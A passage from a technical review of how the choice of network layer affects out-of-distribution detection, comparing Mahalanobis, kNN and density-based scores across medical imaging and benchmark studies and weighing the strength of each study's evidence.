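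The example shows what can happen, but not how often. Its numbers are hand-picked rather than taken from a trained network, and changing A from 0.9 to 0.15 at the late layer would make every detector miss it there. Because the example has only one feature, it leaves out several effects that could favour one score over another in a real network: low-variance directions that Mahalanobis distance magnifies, an unstable covariance matrix, and distances that become alike in high dimensions. It also leaves out pooling and has no case in which Mahalanobis beats the other two scores. Results from Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest this could happen when an OOD input departs slightly from the training data in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

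## Controlled tests with artificial and real artefacts

Testing whether the best layer of a trained network depends on the OOD data requires keeping the network fixed and changing only what makes an input unfamiliar. Anthony and Kamnitsas did this in 2023 with chest X-rays and the Mahalanobis score.

Ordinary benchmarks can't isolate the effect of any one difference between ID and OOD images, because the two sets of photographs may differ in subject, colour and image quality at once. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead pasted artificial shapes onto test scans, so each OOD image matches an ID image except for the artefact.

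### Squares and rings on chest X-rays

Anthony and Kamnitsas selected scans showing either an enlarged heart or pneumothorax (air outside the lung) from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-18 on 90% of these to tell the two conditions apart, and kept 10% for testing. The unaltered test scans were the ID data, and copies with an artefact at a random position were the OOD data. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every module and averaged the AUROC over three training runs.

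The artefacts in the first experiment were grey squares covering 10%, 7.5% or 5% of the image. On a square image, even the smallest is about 22% as wide as the image, and the largest is about 32%. Larger squares were easier to detect, and detection worked better in earlier layers. The AUROC was poor at the last hidden layer, which is the usual default.

The AUROC also tended to be higher after each ReLU than after the convolution and normalisation just before it, probably because the features are averaged over positions. If a channel responds with +1 at one edge of the square and −1 at the opposite edge, the two responses cancel in the average. A ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the +1 remains. After training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel, so the Mahalanobis score should be the same before and after it. A sweep over more than fifty modules therefore contains fewer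 than fifty independent measurements.

When Anthony and Kamnitsas replaced the grey square with a white ring, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. The ring differs from the square in both shape and brightness, so we can't tell which of these moved the peak. But the network and the underlying scans were the same, so this is good evidence that the best layer depends on the OOD pattern.

They also tested whether a weighted sum of the layers' scores could avoid the problem. With $M_\ell(x)$ the Mahalanobis score at layer $\ell$, the sum is

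$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

Lee and colleagues had proposed choosing the weights $\alpha_\ell$ with logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD examples. The best weights for the square made detection of the ring worse, and vice versa. Anthony and Kamnitsas argue that searching for one optimal weighting may be misguided, because a hospital cannot know in advance which OOD patterns it will meet. In independent tests, Krumpl and colleagues also got different weights when they learned them on different OOD datasets, which supports this part of the argument.

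### Pacemakers and patient sex

To check these findings on real data, Anthony and Kamnitsas labelled half of CheXpert's frontal scans by hand for pacemakers and other devices, such as catheters. For each of two tasks, they then trained a network to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from scans without devices. In the first task, the OOD data were scans with pacemakers. In the second, the training scans were all from men, and the OOD data were women's scans.

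They ran both tasks on ResNet-18 and on VGG16, an older convolutional network without residual connections. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent over five splits of the data. Maximum softmax probability is a baseline that uses only the network's confidence in its predicted class.

| Detector | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Sex, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.4 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 56.6 |
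| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.2 |
| Mahalanobis, equal-weight sum of layers | 64.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 70.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| Mahalanobis, oracle layer | 75.1 (module 51) | 72.2 (module 44) | 76.4 (module 40) | 76.3 (module 43) |

The Mahalanobis score is slightly worse than the simplest baseline at the last hidden layer, but it gains 16.6 to 21.1 points at the best layer. Part of that gain comes from choosing the layer on the test data, which a deployed system can't do. However, choosing among a few dozen modules is unlikely to produce 17 points by luck, and the equal-weight sum that excludes the last hidden layer gains at least 11 points without searching for the best layer.

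Deep layers can still be the best choice for some artefacts. On ResNet-18, pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deepest part of the network, although the last hidden layer itself did badly. This is surprising because a pacemaker is a bright foreign object and might be expected to show up best in an early layer, as the grey square did.

### The multi-branch detector

If different patterns show up at different depths, a single score may not be enough. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore built a detector that keeps several scores separate, which they call multi-branch Mahalanobis. It works as follows:

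1. Divide the network at the points where it shrinks its feature maps. This gives four branches in both ResNet-18 and VGG16.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis score after every module in a branch, or only after every ReLU.
3. Subtract the average score that training images receive at that module, and divide by the standard deviation of their scores.
4. Add up the normalised scores within each branch, which gives four scores per input.
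5. Give each branch its own threshold, and flag the input if any of the four scores exceeds its threshold.

For branch $b$ with modules $L_b$, the score is

$$B_b(x) = \sum_{\ell \in L_b} \frac{M_\ell(x) - m_\ell}{s_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation from step 3. Without this normalisation, one layer could dominate the sum. Under a Gaussian model, the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of features, so a layer with 512 channels would typically score eight times as high as one with 64. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an earlier chest X-ray study that dealt with the same problem by dividing each layer's score by its number of channels. The multi-branch version also corrects for differences in spread.

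With ReLU modules only, the best branch nearly matched the oracle layer. On ResNet-18 it reached an AUROC of 76.2% for pacemakers (branch 4) and 71.8% for sex (branch 3), and on VGG16 it reached 76.2% and 76.4%, respectively. Choosing one of four branches is easier than choosing one of fifty modules, but a wrong choice can still make detection much worse. The first branch of ResNet-18 reached only 63.6% for pacemakers.

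The complete detector avoids this choice by using all four branches. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested it on both OOD tasks together, with a ResNet-18 trained on men's scans. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of ID inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs flagged.

| Detector | Both tasks | Sex | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer | 67.64 | 64.63 | 70.37 |
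| Sum with optimised weights | 68.14 | 64.89 | 70.90 |
| Multi-branch, ReLU modules only | 71.40 | 67.26 | 75.16 |

Optimising the weights gained half a point over equal weights, and the multi-branch detector gained another 3.26 points, but Anthony and Kamnitsas found its four thresholds by a grid search on the same two tasks. They describe the result as an upper bound. It shows that suitable thresholds exist, but not that anyone could find them in advance.

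The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of separate branches, because the multi-branch detector used only ReLU modules and normalised its scores, while the simple sums did neither. Either change could account for some of the improvement. A fairer test would apply both to the single sum and set every threshold from ID data alone.

Setting thresholds from ID data alone would make detection harder with the multi-branch detector. Four thresholds that each reject 5% of ID scans could together reject up to 20%. Guaranteeing a total of at most 5% would limit each branch to rejecting 1.25%, and each would then miss more OOD scans. Balanced accuracy at searched thresholds does not show how many more.

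### How far the real tasks support the claim

Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that no single layer is best for all OOD patterns. The tests with squares and rings support this well, but the pacemaker and sex tasks are weaker evidence.

The two optima on ResNet-18, modules 51 and 44, are only about one block apart, since an ordinary block has seven modules (two convolutions, two normalisations, two ReLUs and an addition). Using the deepest branch for both tasks would also make little difference to performance. In a version of the detector that slightly alters each image before scoring it, this branch reached 71.4% on the sex task, against 72.1% for the best branch.

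The layer sweeps on the real tasks also did not keep the training data fixed, which was the main strength of the artificial ones. The pacemaker sweep used networks trained on both sexes, while the sex sweep used networks trained only on men. A shift of one block could therefore come from the different training data rather than from the OOD pattern.

On VGG16, detection performance for both tasks peaked in the deepest branch, at modules 40 and 43, so a single well-chosen layer might have worked for both. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that detection of artificial squares peaked in a different branch of this network, but they don't show those results.

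On the real tasks, the last hidden layer was clearly a poor choice for both networks. But with only two tasks, whose best layers were next to each other, the results don't establish that a detector for realistic hospital data needs several depths. The 2023 experiments also compared layers using only the Mahalanobis score, so they don't show whether kNN or KDE would have performed best at the same layers.

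### Fixing an early layer in advance

The same researchers soon applied their finding to other medical images. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with these artefacts as OOD data. Citing their 2023 results, they used module 5 for the Mahalanobis score and the first branch for the multi-branch version.

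On ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 76.9% for rulers and 77.1% for annotations, while maximum softmax probability had 49.3% and 55.8%. The first branch did slightly better, with 80.7% and 77.4%. Results on VGG16 were similar, with 72.5% on both tasks at module 5, and 73.8% and 76.8% with the first branch. This evidence is useful because the study reports one early layer chosen from earlier results instead of the best of many. However, it includes no results from later layers, so it doesn't test the effect of depth, and a middle layer might have done better.

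Anthony and Kamnitsas justify using the early layer by saying that it detects low-level features such as those of a ruler. The 2023 study tested squares and rings but not rulers, and its pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deepest branch. Using early layers to detect artefacts is therefore a reasonable guess for simple shapes and lines, but not a general rule.

They also made a copy of each of the 478 OOD images with the artefact covered by patches from the same image. They compared the network's diagnoses on the two versions and found that an artefact could make the network more confident. This helps explain why the softmax baseline did so poorly.

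Detecting an artefact is also different from detecting a wrong diagnosis. On the ultrasound images, the Mahalanobis score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 52.7% on ResNet-18, compared with 66.3% for softmax confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas report this weakness at every layer they used, but they don't publish the results for each layer.

### Changing the network and keeping the artefact

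A later experiment reversed the original design by changing what the network had learned and keeping the artefacts the same. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, taught ResNet-18 networks to recognise enlarged hearts in CheXpert scans. One group was trained on the original scans, in which the heart is bright, and the other on copies edited to darken the heart. The OOD images contained squares covering 1% of the image, ranging from very dark to very bright.

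For networks trained on bright hearts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For networks trained on dark hearts, it was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. Both results use the best layer and are averages over 25 training runs. An artefact was easier to detect when it resembled the part of the image that the network used for its diagnosis. The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

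The same square on the same scan can be easier or harder to detect depending on the network's training, so a layer that works for one network may not work for another trained on a different task. This makes it harder to recommend a layer for a given type of artefact.

#### The same ink at different layers

Anthony and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis score at different modules of a ResNet-18 that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. The OOD images contained red, purple or black ink. Red ink, the closest in colour to the lesions, was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most modules. At some modules it was no easier to detect, so a researcher who tested only one of those would have missed the colour effect. The choice of layer therefore affects which colours a detector tends to miss.

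To explain the colour effect, they measured how well each principal component at one early layer separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours. The components that separated them best tended to have high variance in the training data (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis score gives these components little weight, so it may penalise a large change of colour only slightly.

Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions raised the AUROC for ink of dissimilar colours from 63.6% to 75.8% but hardly changed it for red ink. Removing ten made detection worse for both groups. Anthony and colleagues chose the directions using images of colour charts, so the method carried over to a different kind of artefact. It still needs labelled OOD examples to find the directions.

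But this explanation can't be complete. The kNN score doesn't reduce the weight of high-variance directions, yet its AUROC fell more than Mahalanobis's between red ink and ink of other colours, by 15.6 points compared with 13.3.

### What happened with kNN and KDE

The 2026 study comes closest to repeating the layer experiment with the other two scores. Anthony and colleagues ran kNN, KDE and Mahalanobis at 66 places in a ResNet-18, 42 in a VGG16 and 139 in a vision transformer. For each kind of artefact, they reported each method's result at its own best setting. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions. Colour charts are coloured reference patches beside the lesion in some photographs.

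| Artefact | Colour | kNN | KDE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | Similar to lesions | 85.7 | 85.6 | 77.0 |
| Ink | Dissimilar | 70.1 | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| Colour chart | Similar to lesions | 91.3 | 90.5 | 96.7 |
| Colour chart | Dissimilar | 90.6 | 89.0 | 95.4 |

Even when every method uses its best layer, kNN and KDE are better at detecting ink, and Mahalanobis is better at detecting colour charts. Layer choice alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between the three scores.

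Some of these gaps are less certain than they look. Only 22 images contained red ink alone, and averaging over 25 networks doesn't make up for having so few images. The comparison for dissimilar ink is more reliable because it uses over 2,000 images. The search also favoured kNN because Anthony and colleagues tried five values of $k$ at every layer, which gave kNN 330 settings on ResNet-18, compared with 66 each for KDE and Mahalanobis.

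The ranking of the three scores also changed with the network. On VGG16, kNN reached 81.3% for colour charts similar to the lesions, compared with 74.4% for Mahalanobis and 60.1% for KDE. On the vision transformer, kNN and Mahalanobis were practically tied at 91.5% for the same charts, and KDE reached 85.7%.

A search over layers can also fail to find one that works. On photographs of metal nuts with ink of the less similar colour, the best of kNN's 330 settings on ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 36.9%, so kNN usually scored the inked nuts as closer to the training data than the clean test images. The test had only eight OOD images, but Mahalanobis reached 58.3% on the same images.

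Anthony and colleagues publish a full layer-by-layer curve only for Mahalanobis. Their results show how well kNN and KDE can detect these artefacts, but not at which depth they reach that performance, or whether their best layers change with the artefact, as they did for Mahalanobis with the square and the ring.

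## Layer sweeps on convolutional networks

The best layer can look much more stable on ordinary benchmarks, whose OOD images come from other datasets, than in the artefact tests.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine at every layer, using the average absolute activation of each channel. This detector learns a boundary around the training data and scores a new input by its position relative to that boundary. They measured each detector's error on ID test images and one OOD set, then kept the layer with the lowest error.

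For a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer was best on all four OOD sets they tried. These were TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), LSUN and iSUN (two collections of scene photographs) and SVHN (the house numbers). The best layer did move with the training data and the network:

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44 | 13th residual layer | 9th residual layer |
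| VGG-16 | 2nd convolution | 1st max-pooling layer |

The move on VGG-16 is small because the first max-pooling layer comes right after the second convolution. Abdelzad and colleagues say the best layer is always a low-level one, which is true of VGG-16. But a ResNet-44 normally has 21 residual blocks, so if by "residual layer" they mean a block, the thirteenth is just past the middle.

At that layer, the detector had an AUROC of 98.32% on TinyImageNet and 98.68% on SVHN, compared with 73.82% and 96.63% for the Mahalanobis score at the end of the network. The two methods differ in both detector and layer, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the layer. The TinyImageNet result is also slightly inflated because the layer was chosen using that dataset. The other three datasets test whether the chosen layer works on data that wasn't used to select it.

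### Why the best layer moved for artefacts but not for photographs

One possible reason is that the four OOD sets resemble each other more than a square resembles a ring. Each differs from CIFAR-10 in subject, colour and sharpness, and a detector may respond to the same few broad differences in all of them.

The TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images may also share traces of how they were resized. Abdelzad and colleagues used versions shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR images were also shrunk from larger photographs, but a different resizing method can leave different edges and textures. If the detector responded to those traces, the three sets would in effect be testing the same OOD pattern. SVHN comes from a separate source and had the same best layer, which counts against resizing as the whole explanation. A direct test would be to resize every set with the same method and repeat the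 sweep.

The two kinds of study also measured depth on different scales. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's tests on ResNet-18, the best modules for pacemakers and for patient sex were about one block apart. A sweep that measured once per block might have found the same layer, or neighbouring layers, best for both. The real conflict is therefore with the results for artificial shapes, which change much less of an image than replacing it does.

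### Where the middle of a network works best

Depth has a different meaning in a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. An encoder usually shrinks the feature maps and a decoder enlarges them again, so the most compressed features are in the middle. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, trained an nnU-Net of this kind on 160 chest CT scans and used another 39 as ID test data.

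They computed a Mahalanobis score with a single Gaussian, since a whole scan has no class. They also pooled less than usual, repeatedly averaging neighbouring positions in groups of 2 × 2 × 2 until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained. This keeps some information about location.

The layer comparison covers two OOD settings. "Dataset shift" consists of 70 scans from two other public collections, Radiopedia and Mosmed. The "transformed" setting uses the ID test scans after the researchers added artefacts such as blur and noise, or rescaled, rotated and shifted them. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, gives the approximate share of unaltered ID test scans that the detector accepted.

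| Features from | Dataset shift | Transformed | ID test scans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoding block | 81 | 21 | 0–1% |
| Sixth encoding block (middle) | 96 | 86 | 87% |
| First decoding block (middle) | 96 | 84 | 88% |
| Sixth decoding block (last) | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The middle of the network was best in both settings. The AUROC of 21% at the first encoding block means the detector usually scored a transformed scan as more familiar than an original. Reversing the score would raise this to 79%, but it would also lower the AUROC for the other collections from 81% to 19%.

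González and colleagues conclude that OOD scans don't differ enough from the training scans near the input and output. The error rates suggest another explanation for the last decoding block. There, every OOD scan scored far enough from the training scans to be flagged, but so did every ID test scan. The threshold came from training scans, which tend to score as unusually familiar. The final scores also run from 0 to 1, with 1 set at twice the highest training score. If every test scan is beyond that limit, they all tie and the AUROC is exactly 50%, whatever the features contain. The 50% may therefore reflect a badly fitted Gaussian rather than a layer without useful information.

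The middle layers were not the best in a second network, HighResNet, which has no encoder or decoder. For dataset shift, the AUROC was 94% at the seventh block, 50% at a later block and 84% near the end. González and colleagues still prefer the block near the end because its detection error was lower (37% against 47% for the seventh block). By the same calculation as before, the block near the end accepted about 26% of ID test scans and the seventh block about 6%, so neither would be usable with that threshold.

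### The same detector on twenty kinds of brain scan

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) tested this detector on a wider range of OOD data in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*. They trained six networks to segment brain tumours on 651 MRI scans, and used 20 OOD sets with 7,796 scans in total. They compared detectors at one fixed layer with versions that average the scores from all convolutional layers, so the study is not a layer-by-layer sweep.

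Three detectors appear in both forms. MD Pool is the Mahalanobis detector of González and colleagues, and its single-layer form uses the end of the encoder. Spectrum compares the singular values of the feature maps, which summarise how their variation is spread over independent directions. Prototypes averages the features inside the region that the network labels as tumour and compares the result with the same average for ID scans. The single-layer forms of Spectrum and Prototypes use the penultimate convolutional layer. A fourth detector, FRODO, reduces each feature map to one number and then averages Mahalanobis scores over all layers.

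The table gives the AUROC in per cent with an Attention U-Net, the network that outlined tumours most accurately. Each pair lists the single-layer result first and the all-layer average second.

| OOD group | Spectrum | Prototypes | MD Pool | FRODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial changes to ID scans (11 sets) | 86 / 92 | 70 / 71 | 89 / 92 | 95 |
| Other scan types (3 sets) | 98 / 98 | 54 / 86 | 97 / 96 | 99 |
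| Other diagnoses or healthy brains (4 sets) | 59 / 92 | 86 / 98 | 28 / 58 | 92 |
| Other body parts (2 sets) | 100 / 100 | 88 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 |

The end of the encoder worked very well for lung scans but was worse than chance for unfamiliar diagnoses. On healthy brains alone, its AUROC was 12%, probably because tumours make the training scans vary a lot, so a brain without a tumour lies close to the average. A layer that is best in two OOD settings can therefore fail badly in a third, even with the same detector.

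Averaging over layers raised the overall AUROC of all three detectors, but not on every set. On scans with ghosting, a faint repetition of the image, Spectrum's AUROC fell from 66% to 57%. Scans from another hospital were meant to pass as ID, and the network outlined tumours on them slightly better than on the ID test scans. The averaged Spectrum still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 84%, so it would raise many false alarms. FRODO's AUROC on the same scans was 45%.

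### When the Gaussian fit is the problem

FRODO and the all-layer version of MD Pool differ only in how they pool features, yet for unfamiliar diagnoses FRODO had an AUROC of 92% and MD Pool 58%. The number of features probably explains part of this gap. Lambert and colleagues fitted the detectors on 200 scans. MD Pool repeats a pooling step that divides the number of features by about eight until fewer than 10,000 remain, which usually leaves more than 1,000. With more features than scans, the covariance matrix has no true inverse.

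In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) studied this problem with simulated Gaussian data. They drew training and test points from the same distribution, fitted a Gaussian to the training points and measured how far both groups lay from it. The test points lay further out as the number of features grew.

The size of the effect follows from a standard result. With $n$ training points and $D$ features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the training points averages exactly $D$, because the fit adapts to them. For new points from the same Gaussian, the average is approximately

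$$D \cdot \frac{n}{n-D}$$

With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, the squared distances of new ID inputs are about 1.67 times as large as those of the training inputs. With 20,000 training points, the factor is 1.11.

This affects layer sweeps because layers have different numbers of features. If each CIFAR-10 class gets its own covariance, estimated from 5,000 images, the factor in a ResNet-18 is 1.01 in the first stage (64 features) and 1.11 in the last (512). A shared covariance uses all 50,000 images, and the factor stays near 1.01 even in the last stage. Estimation error should therefore matter little in CIFAR-10 sweeps with a shared covariance, but it could decide which layer looks best in a small medical dataset.

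The errors also give arbitrary directions too much weight, which damages the ranking of inputs. Inflated distances alone would be harmless if OOD inputs moved outwards by the same factor and the threshold came from held-out ID data. In another simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, with 2,000 features and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, had an AUROC above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score came close to LOF.

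### Near-OOD and far-OOD data favour different features

The most recent of these experiments is in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (March 2026). Its detector groups the training images of each class into clusters and records the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster, which defines a box. For a new input, it counts the features that fall outside the box of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. At each convolutional layer, the features are the minimum and maximum of each channel and the fraction of positions where the channel is active.

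The experiment starts with the penultimate features of a ResNet-18 and adds convolutional layers one by one, working backwards. The far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. The near-OOD sets are TinyImageNet and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the network was not trained on. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Features | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
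|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| Plus last convolutional layer | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| Plus last two | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| Plus last three | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| Plus last four | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Far-OOD detection improved by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100. Near-OOD detection hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and fell by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100. According to the paper, this is because near-OOD images have the same edges, colours and textures as the training images, so features that describe these add noise rather than signal.

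This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. More than half of the near-OOD loss on CIFAR-100 came from adding the last convolutional layer, which is not an early layer. The penultimate features are averages of the output of the block that ends with this layer, so adding it mainly changed the statistic, from an average to a minimum, a maximum and the active fraction. With two layers added, near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 77.92% using only the minimum and 72.06% using only the active fraction, a larger difference than adding all four layers made.

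Each added layer also contributes more features than the penultimate layer. A layer with 512 channels and three statistics per channel adds 1,536 features to the original 512. After four such layers, the penultimate features make up about 8% of the total. Near-OOD detection may therefore have suffered because the score gave less weight to the penultimate layer, not because the other layers were harmful.

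The paper is also unclear about how early in the network the features are taken. It describes the default setting once as the last two convolutional layers of the network and once as the last two of each residual block. If the first description is right, even the last four layers belong to the final stage of a ResNet-18, so the experiment includes no early features.

Using more layers does not always improve far-OOD detection either. In benchmark results that the paper quotes for the same CIFAR-10 networks, the multi-layer Mahalanobis score had a far-OOD AUROC of 73.90%, against 89.72% for the single-layer version. On near-OOD data the figures were 60.43% and 84.20%.

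### Kernel density one channel at a time

There appears to be no clean published layer sweep for KDE on a convolutional network, with the same density estimate at each depth and every result reported. The closest evidence comes from Erdil and colleagues, whose detector uses all layers together. It works as follows:

1. Pool each feature map to one number per channel.
2. For every channel at every layer, estimate a one-dimensional density from 5,000 random training images.
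3. Make artificial OOD examples by altering training images slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. These are called adversarial images.
4. Train a logistic regression to separate the original images from the adversarial ones, using the channel densities as inputs.
5. Score a new image with the weighted sum that the regression has learned.

With $\hat p_{\ell c}$ the density for channel $c$ of layer $\ell$, and $\alpha_{\ell c}$ its learned weight, the sum is

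$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \sum_c \alpha_{\ell c}\,\hat p_{\ell c}(x)$$

Here a high value means that the input is familiar. The separate densities ignore relations between channels, and the regression only partly corrects for this because it adds the densities without modelling combinations of them. For example, two channels might each take an ordinary value, but the two values might never occur together in training. Both densities would be high, so their sum would also be high and the method would miss the anomaly.

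The weights could also fail on OOD data that don't resemble adversarial images, much as Anthony and Kamnitsas's weights for squares failed on rings. To check this, Erdil and colleagues measured the AUROC of each channel on its own in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was lower in earlier channels and higher in later ones. This pattern was similar for the adversarial images and for SVHN, TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN.

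Abdelzad and colleagues used the same four OOD collections. Within each study, similar depths work better on all four, but those depths differ between the two studies. This may be because single channels and whole layers can behave differently, since an early layer may have many weak channels that separate the data well when a detector combines them. The networks and detectors also differ. Whatever the reason, similar results on these four sets are not strong evidence that a layer or a set of weights will work on other kinds of OOD data.

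The brain-scan experiments in the same paper include a rough comparison between the input and the internal features. For a U-Net trained on scans from one collection, KDE on the pixels had AUROCs of 39.02%, 17.21% and 62.12% on three OOD sets, while the channel-based detector had 90.42%, 96.77% and 95.60%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the pixel version estimates one density in a very large space and the channel-based detector estimates many one-dimensional densities.

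### Whether the order of detectors changes with the layer

At a fixed layer, the ranking of detectors depends on the data and the network. Maciejewski and colleagues compared five scores on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The scores were Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, the same distance with each feature rescaled by its variance, Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance, Mahalanobis distance with per-class covariances, and LOF. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

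| Network | OOD set | Euclidean | Rescaled Euclidean | Mahalanobis, shared | Mahalanobis, per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Noise | 98.81 | 94.57 | 100 | 100 | 99.90 |
| ResNet-101 | SVHN | 93.00 | 86.59 | 91.13 | 89.33 | 93.00 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38 | 86.30 | 78.18 | 85.91 | 87.22 |
| DenseNet-169 | Noise | 98.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.91 |
| DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 75.21 | 85.85 | 81.82 | 81.31 | 83.46 |
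| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29 | 69.77 | 65.65 | 69.42 | 73.36 |

No score is best in every case. On SVHN, Euclidean distance is the worst with the DenseNet but among the best with the ResNet. The shared-covariance Mahalanobis score is perfect on noise but the worst of the five on the two near-OOD sets, where Euclidean distance and LOF do best. The per-class results for the DenseNet need some caution, because 500 images per class are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 1,664 features.

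All these features come from the last convolutional layer, so the experiment cannot show whether the order changes with depth. The other studies don't settle this either, but two show that the order can depend on how a detector uses the features.

Erdil and colleagues compared Gaussian and kernel density estimates (KDE) on a network trained on CIFAR-100, first for whole layers and then for single channels. Averaged over four OOD sets, the FPR95 for whole layers was 24.5% with the Gaussian and 30.0% with KDE. For single channels, KDE was slightly better, at 8.7% against 9.6%. This fits the idea that KDE needs few dimensions to work well. However, the whole-layer Gaussian method was the full Mahalanobis detector, which uses class labels, while KDE ignored them. On CIFAR-10, whole-layer KDE did slightly better than single-channel KDE, so single channels are not always better.

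The other is the brain-scan study by Lambert and colleagues. On scans blurred by patient movement, single-layer MD Pool had an AUROC of 76%, against 66% for single-layer Spectrum. Averaging each detector's scores over all layers raised Spectrum to 97% and lowered MD Pool to 71%. The two single-layer detectors used features from different places in the network, so part of the original gap may have come from the layer rather than the score.

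## Layer sweeps on vision and text transformers

The effect of depth is easier to isolate in vision transformers than in convolutional networks, because the number of features and the spatial resolution usually stay the same from block to block. However, each transformer block has several places to read features from, and the choice among them can matter as much as depth.

### Nearest neighbours at every position

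In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) tested a nearest-neighbour detector on convolutional networks and transformers trained to label every pixel in street photographs. The detector had to locate unfamiliar objects, such as animals, in road scenes.

It scores each position of the feature map separately instead of averaging over the image. For a position with feature vector $t$, the score is the average distance to the $k$ closest training vectors $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(k)}$:

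$$s(t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert t - r_{(i)}\rVert_2$$

Galesso and colleagues used $k = 3$ and stored 100,000 vectors sampled from the training images. They measured average precision (AP), which is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, averaged over many thresholds. A random detector has an AUROC of 50%, but its AP equals the share of OOD pixels in the test images, so AP values are not comparable with AUROCs.

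The table gives the AP in per cent on RoadAnomaly, a set of road photographs from the web, for two convolutional networks.

| Stage | Positions | ResNet50 features | ResNet50 AP | ConvNeXt-T features | ConvNeXt-T AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 × 320 | 256 | 16.9 | 96 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 90 × 160 | 512 | 20.8 | 192 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 45 × 80 | 1,024 | 25.6 | 384 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 22 × 40 | 2,048 | 21.2 | 768 | 27.9 |

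Both networks did best at stage 3. Galesso and colleagues suggest that this stage balances spatial detail against abstraction. Each position in the feature map covers about 16 × 16 pixels of the image at stage 3 and 32 × 32 at stage 4, so a small object is more likely to share a position with ordinary road at stage 4.

The number of features also doubles between the two stages, which may hurt detection because distances become less informative in high dimensions. When Galesso and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T to give the detector fewer features, detection improved. The fall at stage 4 could therefore come from depth, coarser positions or more features, and this sweep can't separate their effects.

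They tried several depths for the transformers and chose the last layer for its performance, though they publish figures only for that layer. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, keeps all its positions at every depth, so resolution might explain why its result differs from those of the convolutional networks. But resolution can't explain the result for MiT-B2, a transformer whose feature maps shrink over four stages much as a ResNet's do.

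### Queries, keys and values

The attention step in a transformer block computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens to determine how much of each token's value to copy. Further processing produces the block's output. Galesso and colleagues ran their detector on the queries, keys, values and block outputs, and obtained the following AP on RoadAnomaly.

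| Network and layer | Queries | Keys | Values | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiT-B2, stage 4 | 79.4 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 48.6 |
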